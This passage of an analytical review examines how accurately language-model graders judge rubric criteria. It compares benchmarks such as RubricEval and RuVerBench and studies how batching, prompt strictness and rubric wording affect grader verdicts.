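| Two arbiters, where the four disagree | 85.4% | 0.69 |

Two annotators labelled a random sample of 160 items from the finished benchmark and settled their differences by discussion. The benchmark's labels matched theirs on 85.0% of items, with a kappa of 0.70. The table's figures imply a higher match: if 97% of the easy labels and 85% of the hard labels were right, the overall match should be about 92%, which is outside the sample's margin of error of roughly ±5.5 points. If the easy labels are 97% right, the hard labels match human judgment only about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and the 85.0% covers both sets, but it suggests that label errors are a serious problem in the hard set, where a perfect grader would lose points for disagreeing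 with wrong labels.

### What selection does to the scores

Pan and colleagues ran four graders on both sets and others on only one. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of these graders. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Grader | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.2% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
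| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

The hard set distinguishes between graders that score similarly on the easy set. Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score almost the same on easy items but differ by 12 points on hard ones.

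The absolute scores are much less informative about ordinary use, because the first step removed the criteria that graders usually get right. GPT-4o's plain accuracy over the easy and hard items together is 71.2%. If it were right on 97% of the discarded five-sixths, its accuracy over the whole pool would be about 93%. The true figure could be lower, since the discarded items include some that the arbiters couldn't resolve, and four graders can agree on a wrong verdict.

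The four graders that did the filtering scored low on the hard set partly because of how its items were chosen. They disagreed on every hard item in the second step, so at least one of them was wrong each time. Their average accuracy on those items in that round could not have exceeded 75%, however good they were. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 come from new runs, but the selection still affects them. GPT-4o took no part in the filtering, so the limit doesn't apply to it directly, though it may share weaknesses with GPT-4.1.

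The easy set instead favors the four graders used for filtering, because its gold labels are the verdicts they agreed on. In a side experiment on a sample of easy items, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 95.7%. The main comparison on the easy set sensibly leaves out the four filtering graders.

Disputed items are also more likely to be ambiguous. When four graders split over whether a response keeps to a persona, the cause may be a weak grader or a criterion that careful people would read differently. Selecting items that graders disagree on collects both kinds, and a single gold label doesn't show which kind an item is.

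### Why the hard set may favour o3

An item could enter the hard set only if the arbiters agreed, so every hard label is a verdict that o3 gave as an arbiter. Pan and colleagues also test o3 as a grader, and its score of 84.8% measures how often it repeats those verdicts without the other graders' reasons, which it had as an arbiter. If o3 misreads a criterion the same way both times, its verdict is scored as correct, and Gemini 3 Pro would lose a point on that item if it read the criterion correctly.

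The size of this advantage is hard to judge without human labels for the hard items. On the disputed cases that do have human labels, o3 was right 79.9% of the time, about five points below its score on the hard set. But the two sets contain different items, and half of the human-labelled responses had been edited, so the gap is only weak evidence of how large the advantage is. The advantage clearly has limits, because DeepSeek-R1, the other arbiter, scores only 73.6% as a grader. Still, o3 leads Gemini 3 Pro by less than two points of balanced accuracy and trails it slightly on macro F1 (79.1 against 79.5), so even a small advantage could explain why it ranks first.

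### RuVerBench and its human labels

RuVerBench has 2,458 human-labeled items, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on coding. The reports average 7,100 tokens (a token is usually a little shorter than a word). In the coding items, the grader reads a trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Trajectories average 49,400 tokens, and the longest have 180 turns. The report criteria come from three benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics. The coding criteria come from OctoBench, which tests whether coding agents follow instructions from users, system prompts and project files.

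The RuVerBench team removed criteria that call for personal preference, depend on missing information, duplicate others or combine several independent conditions. They also removed criteria that people couldn't label reproducibly. For example, they kept "Use the most up-to-date information" only if the task fixed a source or date. They removed about 6% of the source criteria because they were too ambiguous or unverifiable.

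Two groups then labelled the whole benchmark without seeing each other's answers or any grader's verdicts. One group consisted of hired teams, one per domain, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot test, and the other was internal. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa = 0.81), and the RuVerBench team rechecked the evidence to settle each disagreement. The table compares the balanced accuracy of the best grader in each domain with that of both groups.

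| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Best grader | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Average of the two groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

On research reports, the best grader, the internal annotators and the hired annotators score within two points of each other. On coding, humans average 90.5%, but the two groups are more than eight points apart. The best grader beats the internal annotators but scores well below the hired ones, who had to know Python, Linux and how coding agents work. Whether it counts as "near human" therefore depends on which group it is compared with. The coding scores are also less precise. Only 145 coding criteria are unmet, and these determine half of the balanced accuracy, so each score has a margin of about ±3 points.

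The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair to the graders. Where the two human groups agreed, their answer became the gold label, so neither could be marked wrong. Where they disagreed, in 9.6% of cases, exactly one was marked right. Their average plain accuracy must therefore be 100 − 9.6 / 2, or 95.2%, however many mistakes they share. A grader that avoids a shared mistake is marked wrong. Nobody knows how many such mistakes there are.

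The team tested 18 graders, some as small as Llama 3.1 8B, and the weaker models did much worse than the best ones, especially on coding. The team also ran gpt-oss-120b nine times on a fifth of the benchmark, and its most frequent verdict on each criterion was wrong for 19.8% of the coding criteria. A grader that accepted everything would be wrong on only 17% of the full coding set, though its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the differences between models, because the standard deviation of the coding score was at most 1.1 points for the six models run repeatedly. The wording of the prompt matters more for weaker models, and a stricter prompt alone raised Qwen3.5 27B's coding score by 11.8 points.

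The graders' rankings don't depend much on which model produced the work. When the team ranked the graders separately on each model's coding trajectories, the correlations between the rankings were 0.78 to 0.89.

### Which criteria fail

Pan and colleagues sort their criteria into 13 types and report the plain accuracy of four graders on each. A selection of these results shows how the graders differ.

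| Type of criterion | Qwen3 235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of elements | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| Format and structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Coherence across turns | 91.0% | 89.0% | 75.6% | 74.2% |
| Completing a task | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Keeping to a role | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| All criteria | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

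Averaged over the four graders, scores for the different types of criterion range only from 75% for completing a task to 82% for coherence across turns. Scores for the graders range from 71% to 86%, so the choice of grader matters more than the type of criterion. Some weaknesses are specific to one model. For example, GPT-4o does worst at judging whether items appear in the required order, such as by publication date, while gpt-oss-120b does best at this.

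Pan and colleagues identify five types of criteria that cause trouble for most graders: topic scope, format, quality, task completion and role. All but format involve a matter of degree. For example, one criterion requires the model to stay in character as a painfully shy 11-year-old girl but doesn't specify how shy she must seem. Many format rules are exact, and Pan and colleagues suggest checking them with a program. However, the four graders' average on format is less than a point below their overall average, which is weak evidence that format is unusually hard. The benchmark also includes only disputed criteria, so a type that graders normally find easy may look harder than it is.

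The claim that compositional instructions are the hardest is open to a similar doubt. Most graders get their lowest macro F1 on them, but average balanced accuracy across all twelve graders on the hard set is 69% for compositional instructions, 69% for single requests with several constraints and 67% for system prompts. Compositional instructions may only seem harder because the mix of met and unmet labels shifts macro F1.

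The RuVerBench team examined individual errors and found two main patterns. In the first, "partial satisfaction", the grader accepts a criterion that is only partly met. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its F-test and its findings on industry diversification. Qwen3.5 27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a report as limited to 2019–2023 because the report stated that time frame, although some of its evidence was older. After seeing a few examples, GPT-5.4 accepted that an agent had merged similar software tests into parameterized ones, but it overlooked other tests that still repeated each other.

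In the second pattern, "requirement expansion", the grader does the reverse, adding a condition and rejecting a response that meets the criterion. For example, one report described a GitHub filter that detects matches with public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion unmet because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

As another example, suppose an assistant's confidential system prompt contains a password and an order never to share it. A user asks for the password, and the assistant replies that its instructions forbid sharing it. The reply meets the criterion that the assistant keeps the password secret, but not the criterion that it keeps its instructions confidential, because it discloses one of them. A grader that treats any refusal as good behaviour will mark both criteria as met, which is a false positive on the second. A grader that marks both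 as unmet because of the leak gives a false negative on the first, which covers only the password. To get both right, the grader has to compare the reply with the exact wording of each criterion.

Sometimes a grader replaces the criterion with a rule of its own. In one case the criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. In a less clear-cut case, the criterion required an agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this, presumably because the agent already knew the contents. Many programmers would agree with Gemini, but the gold label follows the criterion's wording and marks it as not met.

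Part of the problem may be that graders and annotators worked from different instructions. Annotators had to mark a criterion unmet if the response omitted a required qualifier, judge actions rather than announced plans, and find positive evidence before marking anything met. For research reports, graders had to accept a response that expressed the "main content" of the criterion and reject partial coverage, but they could easily conclude that a missing F-test was a minor detail. Giving graders the annotators' full guidelines would show how many errors come from misunderstanding the standard.

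Leading graders mostly make different errors. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two graders' errors is 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. RuVerBench concludes that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion, which is a little too strong. If overlap is the number of shared errors divided by the number of items that either grader gets wrong, two independent graders would overlap by only 2.6% if each had an error rate of 5%, and by about 5% if each had an error rate of 10%. The measured overlap is several times as high, so some criteria are difficult for all three.

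A grader's strictness varies with the type of task. GPT-5.4 is strict on coding, where it often treats optional conditions as mandatory, but more permissive on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 is strict on research reports and more permissive on coding.

### "Far from solved" and near human

Pan and colleagues removed the criteria on which graders agreed, so RubricEval is a concentrated sample of difficult and ambiguous cases. RuVerBench removed the criteria that people couldn't label reliably, so it is closer to the everyday mix of clear cases. RubricEval's most discouraging results also come from older models such as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scores 27 points higher than GPT-4o on the hard set. The best graders can therefore be close to human performance on well-written criteria, while many graders still struggle with disputed ones.

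The RuVerBench team could test this explanation because it has verdicts from 18 graders on every item. It could report accuracy on only the items where strong graders disagree. If accuracy fell to RubricEval's level, selection would explain most of the gap. Otherwise, if scores stayed high, the remaining possible causes would be RubricEval's labels and its older graders.

Even a grader with near-human accuracy would make errors in most long evaluations. ResearchRubrics has about 26 criteria per task. At an error rate of 5.3% per criterion, the grader would make 1.4 mistakes per report on average. If the mistakes were independent, it would get every verdict right on about a quarter of the reports.

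### Graders released since June 2026

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark of 60 software tasks by senior engineers, compared the newest graders with people. It tested Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, all released in September 2026 or later. Each agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of verdicts, and two engineers agreed with each other on 85%. This fits the RuVerBench result, but the comparison covers only five tasks. The engineers could also see the graders' verdict whenever all three graders agreed, which may have raised agreement both with the graders and between engineers.

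Even with that level of agreement, the final result can be in doubt. In *sudo L7*, each task has about six criteria in the most important category, and an attempt fails if it misses any of them. If a grader and an engineer disagreed on 15% of these criteria, with each disagreement independent of the others, they would agree on all six in only 38% of attempts. They could reach the same overall result more often, because an attempt that misses one criterion fails regardless of the others.

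In investment banking, graders remain further behind the experts. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two bankers judge 2,464 criteria on spreadsheets, slides and other files from AI agents. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. A grader based on Gemini 3 Flash, which could open the files and run its own checks, reached an F1 of 0.864 on the unmet criteria. The bankers' agreement rate implies that one banker would score about 0.88 against the other, and about 0.94 against the final labels if the reviewer changed little besides the disagreements. The 0.94 is the fairer comparison because the grader was also scored against the final labels. Access to the files was important on the banking tasks, where Autorubric, which reads the record of the agent's work but not the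 files, fell behind. On a separate set of personal productivity tasks, it came close to the best grader.

Recent graders still differ in strictness. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for instruction following, had three graders score the same set of responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with gpt-oss-120b and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) regraded 20 laboratory tasks with Claude Opus 5. On a scale with several levels, its grades exactly matched the original grader's 81.2% of the time. It was slightly more generous, raising the average score from 0.41 to 0.47. The largest increase, 0.106, went to Claude Opus 5's own answers, but increases were generally larger for models that already scored well, so this isn't necessarily favouritism. Neither comparison has human labels, so they can't show which grader is right.

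## Rewording, reordering and batching the same criteria

The same grader can also give different verdicts on the same response when only the question changes. Anyone setting up a grader must choose whether to ask about criteria one at a time or as a list, whether to ask for reasons, and how to word the criteria and instructions. Some of these choices matter as much as the choice of model.

### One criterion or the whole list

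Pan and colleagues tested two of these choices together on a sample of RubricEval's disputed criteria. The grader received either one criterion per call or the whole list for a response, and it either gave its verdicts straight away or wrote out its reasons first. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Grader | One criterion per call | Whole list in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reasons first | 82.2% | 70.4% |
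| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasons first | 77.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, verdict only | 69.0% | 61.0% |

Asking about one criterion at a time gains 7 to 12 points, asking for reasons gains 7 to 9, and the two gains roughly add up. Both also require more computation. The source benchmarks have 4.8 criteria per instruction on average, so asking about each one separately takes nearly five times as many calls, and asking for reasons means each call has to generate more text.

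Pan and colleagues chose their items in a way that exaggerates the first gain. They kept only criteria on which four graders, including GPT-4.1, had disagreed in list mode, which puts list mode at a disadvantage. The easy labels also come partly from GPT-4.1's own single-criterion verdicts.

| With reasons | Easy set, one criterion | Easy set, whole list | Hard set, one criterion | Hard set, whole list |
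|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 79.8% | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.0% | 77.2% | 62.8% | 57.6% |

On the hard set, whose labels came from two other models, graders scored only 4 to 5 points higher when judging single criteria than when judging a list. The true gap may be larger, because wrong labels shrink the measured difference. If 30% of the hard labels were wrong at random, a true gap of 10 points would show up as about 4. Pan and colleagues report that graders do better with single criteria on both sets and for every type of instruction. This is true of the overall scores, but on hard items with a system prompt, both graders did better with the list when they gave reasons (67.4% against 63.2% for GPT-4.1). The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but measuring its size on ordinary criteria would take a random sample with human labels.

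Asking for written reasons helps about as much on the hard set (7 to 12 points) as on the easy one (8 to 11). However, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 32B work through a problem before answering only when asked to. Many newer graders do so by default, so they probably gain less from being asked.

In another experiment, three graders scored the same responses from one small model on CFBench, a Chinese benchmark for following constraints. When they judged the whole list of criteria at once without giving reasons, the share of criteria they judged met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they judged one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62%–74%. This makes scores from different graders more comparable, but without gold labels, the experiment can't show whether the graders converged on the right answer.

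RAND's finding that a single call often beat item-by-item grading doesn't contradict any of this, because it concerned total scores rather than single verdicts.

### The cost of larger batches

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used a fifth of RuVerBench, the benchmark they introduced, to measure the effect of batching. Putting n criteria in one call reduces the number of calls by a fraction of 1 − 1/n. The table gives the average change in balanced accuracy from single-criterion calls and the range across graders. The figures for reports cover six graders, and those for coding cover four of the six (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.1 and Seed 2.0 Pro).

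| Criteria per call | Calls saved | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −1.0 (−3.7 to +1.8) | −8.9 (−20.0 to −1.9) |
| 3 | 67% | −3.5 (−6.5 to +2.3) | −21.1 (−27.8 to −11.5) |
| 4 | 75% | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.8) | −24.0 (−31.3 to −15.7) |
| 5 | 80% | – | −28.1 (−35.4 to −19.7) |

Batching criteria has little effect on accuracy for research reports, and one grader, Qwen3.5 27B, improved slightly at every batch size. On coding, all six graders lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. Batching also saves the most tokens on coding, because the trajectories are so long. For an average trajectory, the grader reads about 247,000 tokens in five separate calls, compared with 49,000 in one call.

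The exact sizes of the coding losses are unreliable. A fifth of the coding set contains only about 29 unmet criteria, and the score averages balanced accuracy over four categories, so a single verdict on an unmet criterion can move it by almost two points. The batch prompt puts all of an output's criteria into one call, so the rows of the table probably come from different trajectories. In that case, each row has only a handful of unmet criteria, and one verdict could move its score by about six points. That would explain why Kimi K2.6 lost 31.3 points with four criteria but only 19.7 with five. Chance is a much less likely explanation for all six graders losing accuracy.

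### Why lists lower accuracy

Pan and colleagues suggest that a grader with a long list may miss individual criteria, and that the criteria interfere with one another. A grader that misses a criterion never looks for the relevant evidence. When criteria interfere, a verdict of "met" on one makes "met" more likely on the next, even if the grader looks for the evidence.

Outright skipping of criteria is unlikely to be the graders' main problem. If it were, asking for a reason on each criterion should help much more with lists than with single criteria, but it helped about equally (7.0 points against 6.7 for GPT-4.1, and 9.0 against 8.4 for Qwen2.5 32B). However, a grader can write a plausible reason without searching very hard.

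The number of criteria doesn't explain the losses well either. Pan and colleagues' source benchmarks have about 4.5 criteria per instruction for multi-turn conversations and 4.9 for conversations with a system prompt. When giving reasons, GPT-4.1 lost 25.6 points on the multi-turn conversations if it judged the whole list, but only 1.8 on those with a system prompt. Qwen2.5 32B lost 15.9 and 0.4 points, respectively. Peng and colleagues' results also depend more on the material than on the batch size. A coding trajectory is about seven times as long as a research report, and the evidence for one criterion may be scattered over many tool calls. Both patterns would make sense if a grader with several questions searches less thoroughly for the evidence on each.

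There is less evidence on whether one verdict influences the next. The grader in Zhu's experiment tended to make several errors within the same answer, which could be a sign of such influence, but could also happen because some answers are harder to judge. Shuffling the list would test this more directly, since a criterion's verdict should not depend on which criterion comes before it. Another test would be to show the grader the full list but ask for only one verdict. If accuracy recovered, the problem would be making several decisions rather than reading several criteria.

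Some of the losses may come from answers that couldn't be parsed. A batched answer has to be a valid list with a verdict for every criterion, and Peng and colleagues assigned random labels when they couldn't parse one, so a failed batch of five produces five random verdicts. Parsing failures can't easily explain the whole coding loss. The four graders average about 81% on the full coding set, so about three-quarters of the batches of four would have to fail to lower their score by 24 points. A much lower failure rate could still make batching look less accurate than it is. Peng and colleagues also required an identifier with each verdict, so that a skipped criterion wouldn't shift all later verdicts by one place.

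### Stricter and looser instructions

Peng and colleagues also added a sentence or two to the grader's instructions without changing the criteria. The strict version told the grader to reject anything that met a criterion only implicitly, ambiguously or partially. The flexible version told it to accept any wording with the same meaning. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points.

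| Grader | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

They conclude that weaker graders are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest on coding gained the most from strict instructions, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six on coding, lost 9.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash reacted more to the flexible version than either weak model did. A grader's initial threshold may matter more than its overall ability. An instruction to be strict would help a grader that accepts too much and harm one that is already demanding. A prompt tuned on one grader may therefore make another worse.

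The smaller changes on research reports could easily be due to chance. The flexible version also added little there, because the default instructions already told graders to accept different terminology.

### Reversed and paraphrased rubrics

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a rubric's wording or order affects a model's scores. They had GPT-4o mini score student essays, summaries, essays by learners of English, and sentences written from structured data, using the original rubric, a version with the order reversed, and a paraphrase. In their example of the reversed version, the descriptions of the score levels run from 1 to 5 instead of from 5 to 1. For each version, they measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

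One study compared its own system, RULERS, with four existing methods. RULERS converts the rubric once into a fixed checklist of 20 items, requires the grader to support its scores with evidence from the text, and uses 200 human-scored examples to map the results onto the human scale. Agreement stayed fairly stable for RULERS but tended to shift more for methods that relied more directly on the rubric's text. The difference was smaller for the sentences written from data, where the rubric is short and clear.

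This is encouraging for fixed checklists, but it doesn't prove that the underlying judgments were stable. If a paraphrase made the grader harsher on every text, refitting the final mapping could hide the change. Average agreement can also stay the same while individual scores move in opposite directions. And although a fixed checklist applies the same questions to every text, converting the rubric into a checklist again might produce somewhat different questions. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the rubric for summaries three times, the number of items needing a sentence-level quotation averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

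The test used one small grader that scored on a scale. A yes-or-no criterion has no score levels to reverse, so the nearest equivalent would be to shuffle the criteria in a batch.

### When rewording changes the question

Some paraphrases change the standard. One of Hong and colleagues' rubrics describes the best explanations as "completely logical", while the paraphrase requires "flawless reasoning". An essay with one trivial slip might pass the first and fail the second. A rewording is harmless only if careful readers would give every possible response the same label under both wordings. Otherwise the model may be right to change its verdict, and the gold labels have to change too.

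A test of reworded criteria needs some rewordings that change the right answer and some that don't, like the two kinds of edit in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. If none of the rewordings changed the right answer, a grader that overlooked every change would pass.

Common defects in criteria can look like minor rewordings. These invented examples use the rubric for the friend with a peanut allergy:

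| Defect | Criterion | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | The response gives appropriate advice about epinephrine. | Each grader decides what "appropriate" means. |
| Missing reference value | The response states the correct dose of epinephrine. | The grader has to supply the dose from memory. |
| Bundled conditions | The response tells the user to call emergency services and use an injector. | A response may do only one of the two. |
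| Needless rigidity | The response contains the words "epinephrine auto-injector". | "Use his EpiPen" fails. |

Bundling also makes each grading error change the score more. With the original weights of 5 and 3, a response that only tells the user to call emergency services earns 5/8 on these two criteria. If they are bundled into one criterion of weight 8, the same response should score 0, but a grader that accepts partial fulfilment gives it 8/8. In *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore require each of their 12,337 criteria to check only one thing. For example, citing a legal provision, identifying when it applies and applying it to the facts would be three criteria. They argue that this makes the task easier for cheap graders, which no longer have to work out several requirements from one sentence.

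*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates rubrics for about 110,000 prompts, then makes them harder so that they can separate excellent responses from exceptional ones. In the paper's example, "Is the code correct?" becomes whether the code handles an edge case with O(n) complexity, meaning that its running time grows no faster than the size of the input. The new criterion is more specific, but it combines two conditions and rejects slower code that the old one would have accepted, so the two pass rates can't be compared.

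Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, started with 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, they made 720 damaged versions, each with one of eight defects in a quarter, half or three-quarters of its criteria. The defects included all four in the table, plus duplicated and missing criteria. GPT-5.5 then rated the rubrics, partly by simulating a panel of five experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential.

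A simple classifier identified the defect from changes in 17 such measurements 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Most of its errors confused vague wording with missing references, or rigid criteria with criteria that miss the purpose of the task. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when it was given the task and the rubric and asked to name the defect. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and it didn't correctly identify any of the 60 rubrics with missing references. Claude's test was harder in one respect, because the classifier could compare each damaged rubric with its original. Still, the result suggests that asking a strong model to proofread a rubric is an unreliable way to catch criteria that can't be checked.

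Merging criteria made rubrics score higher on one measure, average relevance to the task, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. Aich and colleagues warn that a system trained to write rubrics with high average relevance would learn to bundle several conditions into one criterion.

All these measurements are of the rubrics themselves, so they don't show how many verdicts a grader gets wrong because of each defect. Measuring that would require grading the same responses with the clean and damaged rubrics, and having experts relabel the responses under the damaged wording. Vague criteria might lower agreement between the experts as well as the grader's accuracy, whereas a needlessly rigid criterion could produce near-perfect agreement even though it tests the wrong thing.

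### When "met" means bad

Negative criteria add another difficulty, because a grader may take "met" to mean that the response is satisfactory. Suppose the criterion "The response tells the user to give an antihistamine tablet" has a weight of −4. The right verdict for a response that recommends the tablet is "met", but the grader may answer "unmet". If two responses both tell the user to call emergency services and use an injector, but only one also recommends the tablet, the correct scores are 1.0 without the tablet and 0.5 with it. If the grader reverses the negative criterion, the two scores swap.

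The wording of a grader's prompt can encourage this mistake. Peng and colleagues' prompt for coding uses the verdicts "success" and "fail", which work because their criteria describe desired behaviour, such as not quoting the system prompt. If the same prompt were used with the criterion "The assistant quotes the system prompt", the grader would have to report a leak as a "success". Chen and colleagues do use negative criteria, with weights as low as −10. Their scoring formula counts points when a response "triggers" a criterion, a neutral term that suits faults. But they also describe the grader as deciding whether a response "satisfies" the criterion, which is easier to misread when the criterion describes a legal error.

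Rewording faults as things to avoid, as *V-Rubrics* does, makes "met" a good result again, but it can lead a grader to reject responses that avoid a fault by not mentioning the subject. In Peng and colleagues' prompt for research reports, the grader decides whether the response "adequately covers" the criterion and expresses its main content. Suppose the criterion is "The response does not recommend an antihistamine tablet". A response that never mentions tablets meets this criterion but doesn't express its content, so a grader that follows the prompt literally could mark it as unmet.

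Pan and colleagues report plain accuracy separately for criteria that require some content and criteria that forbid it, such as a ban on the letter "e". Comparing the two gives a rough check on whether negation itself is hard for models.

| Grader | Must include | Must not include |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| o3-mini | 80.6% | 83.9% |

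Three of the four graders did slightly better on the prohibitions, so there is no sign of a general problem with "not". However, the two groups contain different criteria and responses, and may have different shares of met labels. More importantly, "met" is the good outcome in both groups, so the comparison doesn't test criteria with negative weights, where "met" is the bad outcome.

A direct test would have the grader judge the same responses against both "recommends the tablet" and "does not recommend the tablet". Exactly one of the two should be "met" for each response. If a response that doesn't recommend the tablet gets "met" on both, the grader has probably judged whether the response was good instead of whether the statement was true.

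## Graders that accept too much and graders that reject too much

Two graders can be equally accurate and still make opposite mistakes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compares 60 grader designs, which combine ten models, three prompts of increasing length and two levels of reasoning effort. The designs were tested on 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects. Each grader saw the question, an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the verified solution, and decided whether the answer was correct. This task is close to judging a single criterion that includes the correct answer.

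Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design fell below 92.7%. To show which way the graders err, Vaugrante and Hagendorff calculate the share of errors that are false positives:

leniency rate = false positives / (false positives + false negatives)

Over all 600 answers, the share of errors that were false positives ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On 124 "near-agreement" items, where at least 90% but not all of the designs gave the same verdict, it ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of these extremes rest on very few errors, such as GPT-5.5's 0%, which comes from 5 errors in 744 verdicts. But GPT-5.6 Terra made 57 errors, all false negatives, and Gemini 3.7 Flash made 27, all false positives, so those two clearly lean in opposite directions.

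The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. The leniency rate over all items was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt that added rules, steps and 14 worked examples. On the near-agreement items alone, it fell from 70.2% to 12.6%. Reasoning effort made little difference (69.2% at the default level, 66.9% at the low level).

The gold labels come partly from the graders themselves. Where at least 90% of the grader designs agreed, their majority verdict became the label, so a mistake that nearly all of them shared would count as correct. People labelled only the other 47 items, which the study calls ambiguous. The graders made four-fifths of their errors on these items, and 78% of those errors were false positives, where the grader was too lenient. On the items with near agreement, only 29% of errors were false positives, so most came from being too strict.

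Only 34% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's verdicts on ambiguous items were correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that it favours answers from a related model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers it graded. It may instead be lenient whichever model wrote the answer. Having it grade answers from another company's model would help to show which explanation is right.

### Why the leniency rate can mislead

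The leniency rate can fall because there are fewer false positives or more false negatives. The study's error totals show how much each count changed. Each row covers about 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | False positives | False negatives | Leniency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short, with 4 examples | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long, with 14 examples | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompt removed 81 false positives but added 150 false negatives. The short prompt removed 47 false positives and added 27 false negatives, so it slightly improved accuracy. The long prompt cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency rate (the share of its errors that are false positives) from 83% to 29%, but only because false negatives rose from 4 to 54. Its false positives also rose, from 19 to 22. For gpt-oss-120b, false positives fell from 16 to 4, while false negatives rose from 9 to 25.

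Most of the added false negatives are on near-agreement items, where the long prompt removed 13 false positives and added 125 false negatives. On the ambiguous items, it removed 68 false positives and added 25 false negatives, reducing total errors. Some of the 125 may not be mistakes. Under the long prompt, the grader must reject an answer if its reasoning contains a critical error, even if the final value matches. But the study uses the same gold label for all three prompts, so correctly applying that rule could count as a false negative.

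The leniency rate also depends on the share of criteria that are met. For the earlier example of a grader that accepts 97.5% of met criteria and rejects 40% of unmet ones, the rate is 96% if half the criteria are met, 86% if 80% are met and 56% if 95% are met. The rate is useful for comparing graders on the same items but not across datasets.

### Exam answers and Arabic dialects

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, also reports that most of its grader's errors on single criteria were false positives, but gives no counts. The grader, a Brazilian model called Sabiá-4, turned the official expected answers into criteria and then judged responses against them. Two reviewers independently labelled 200 pairs of response and criterion. They agreed with each other on 94.5% (kappa 0.82), while the grader agreed with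 one on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64).

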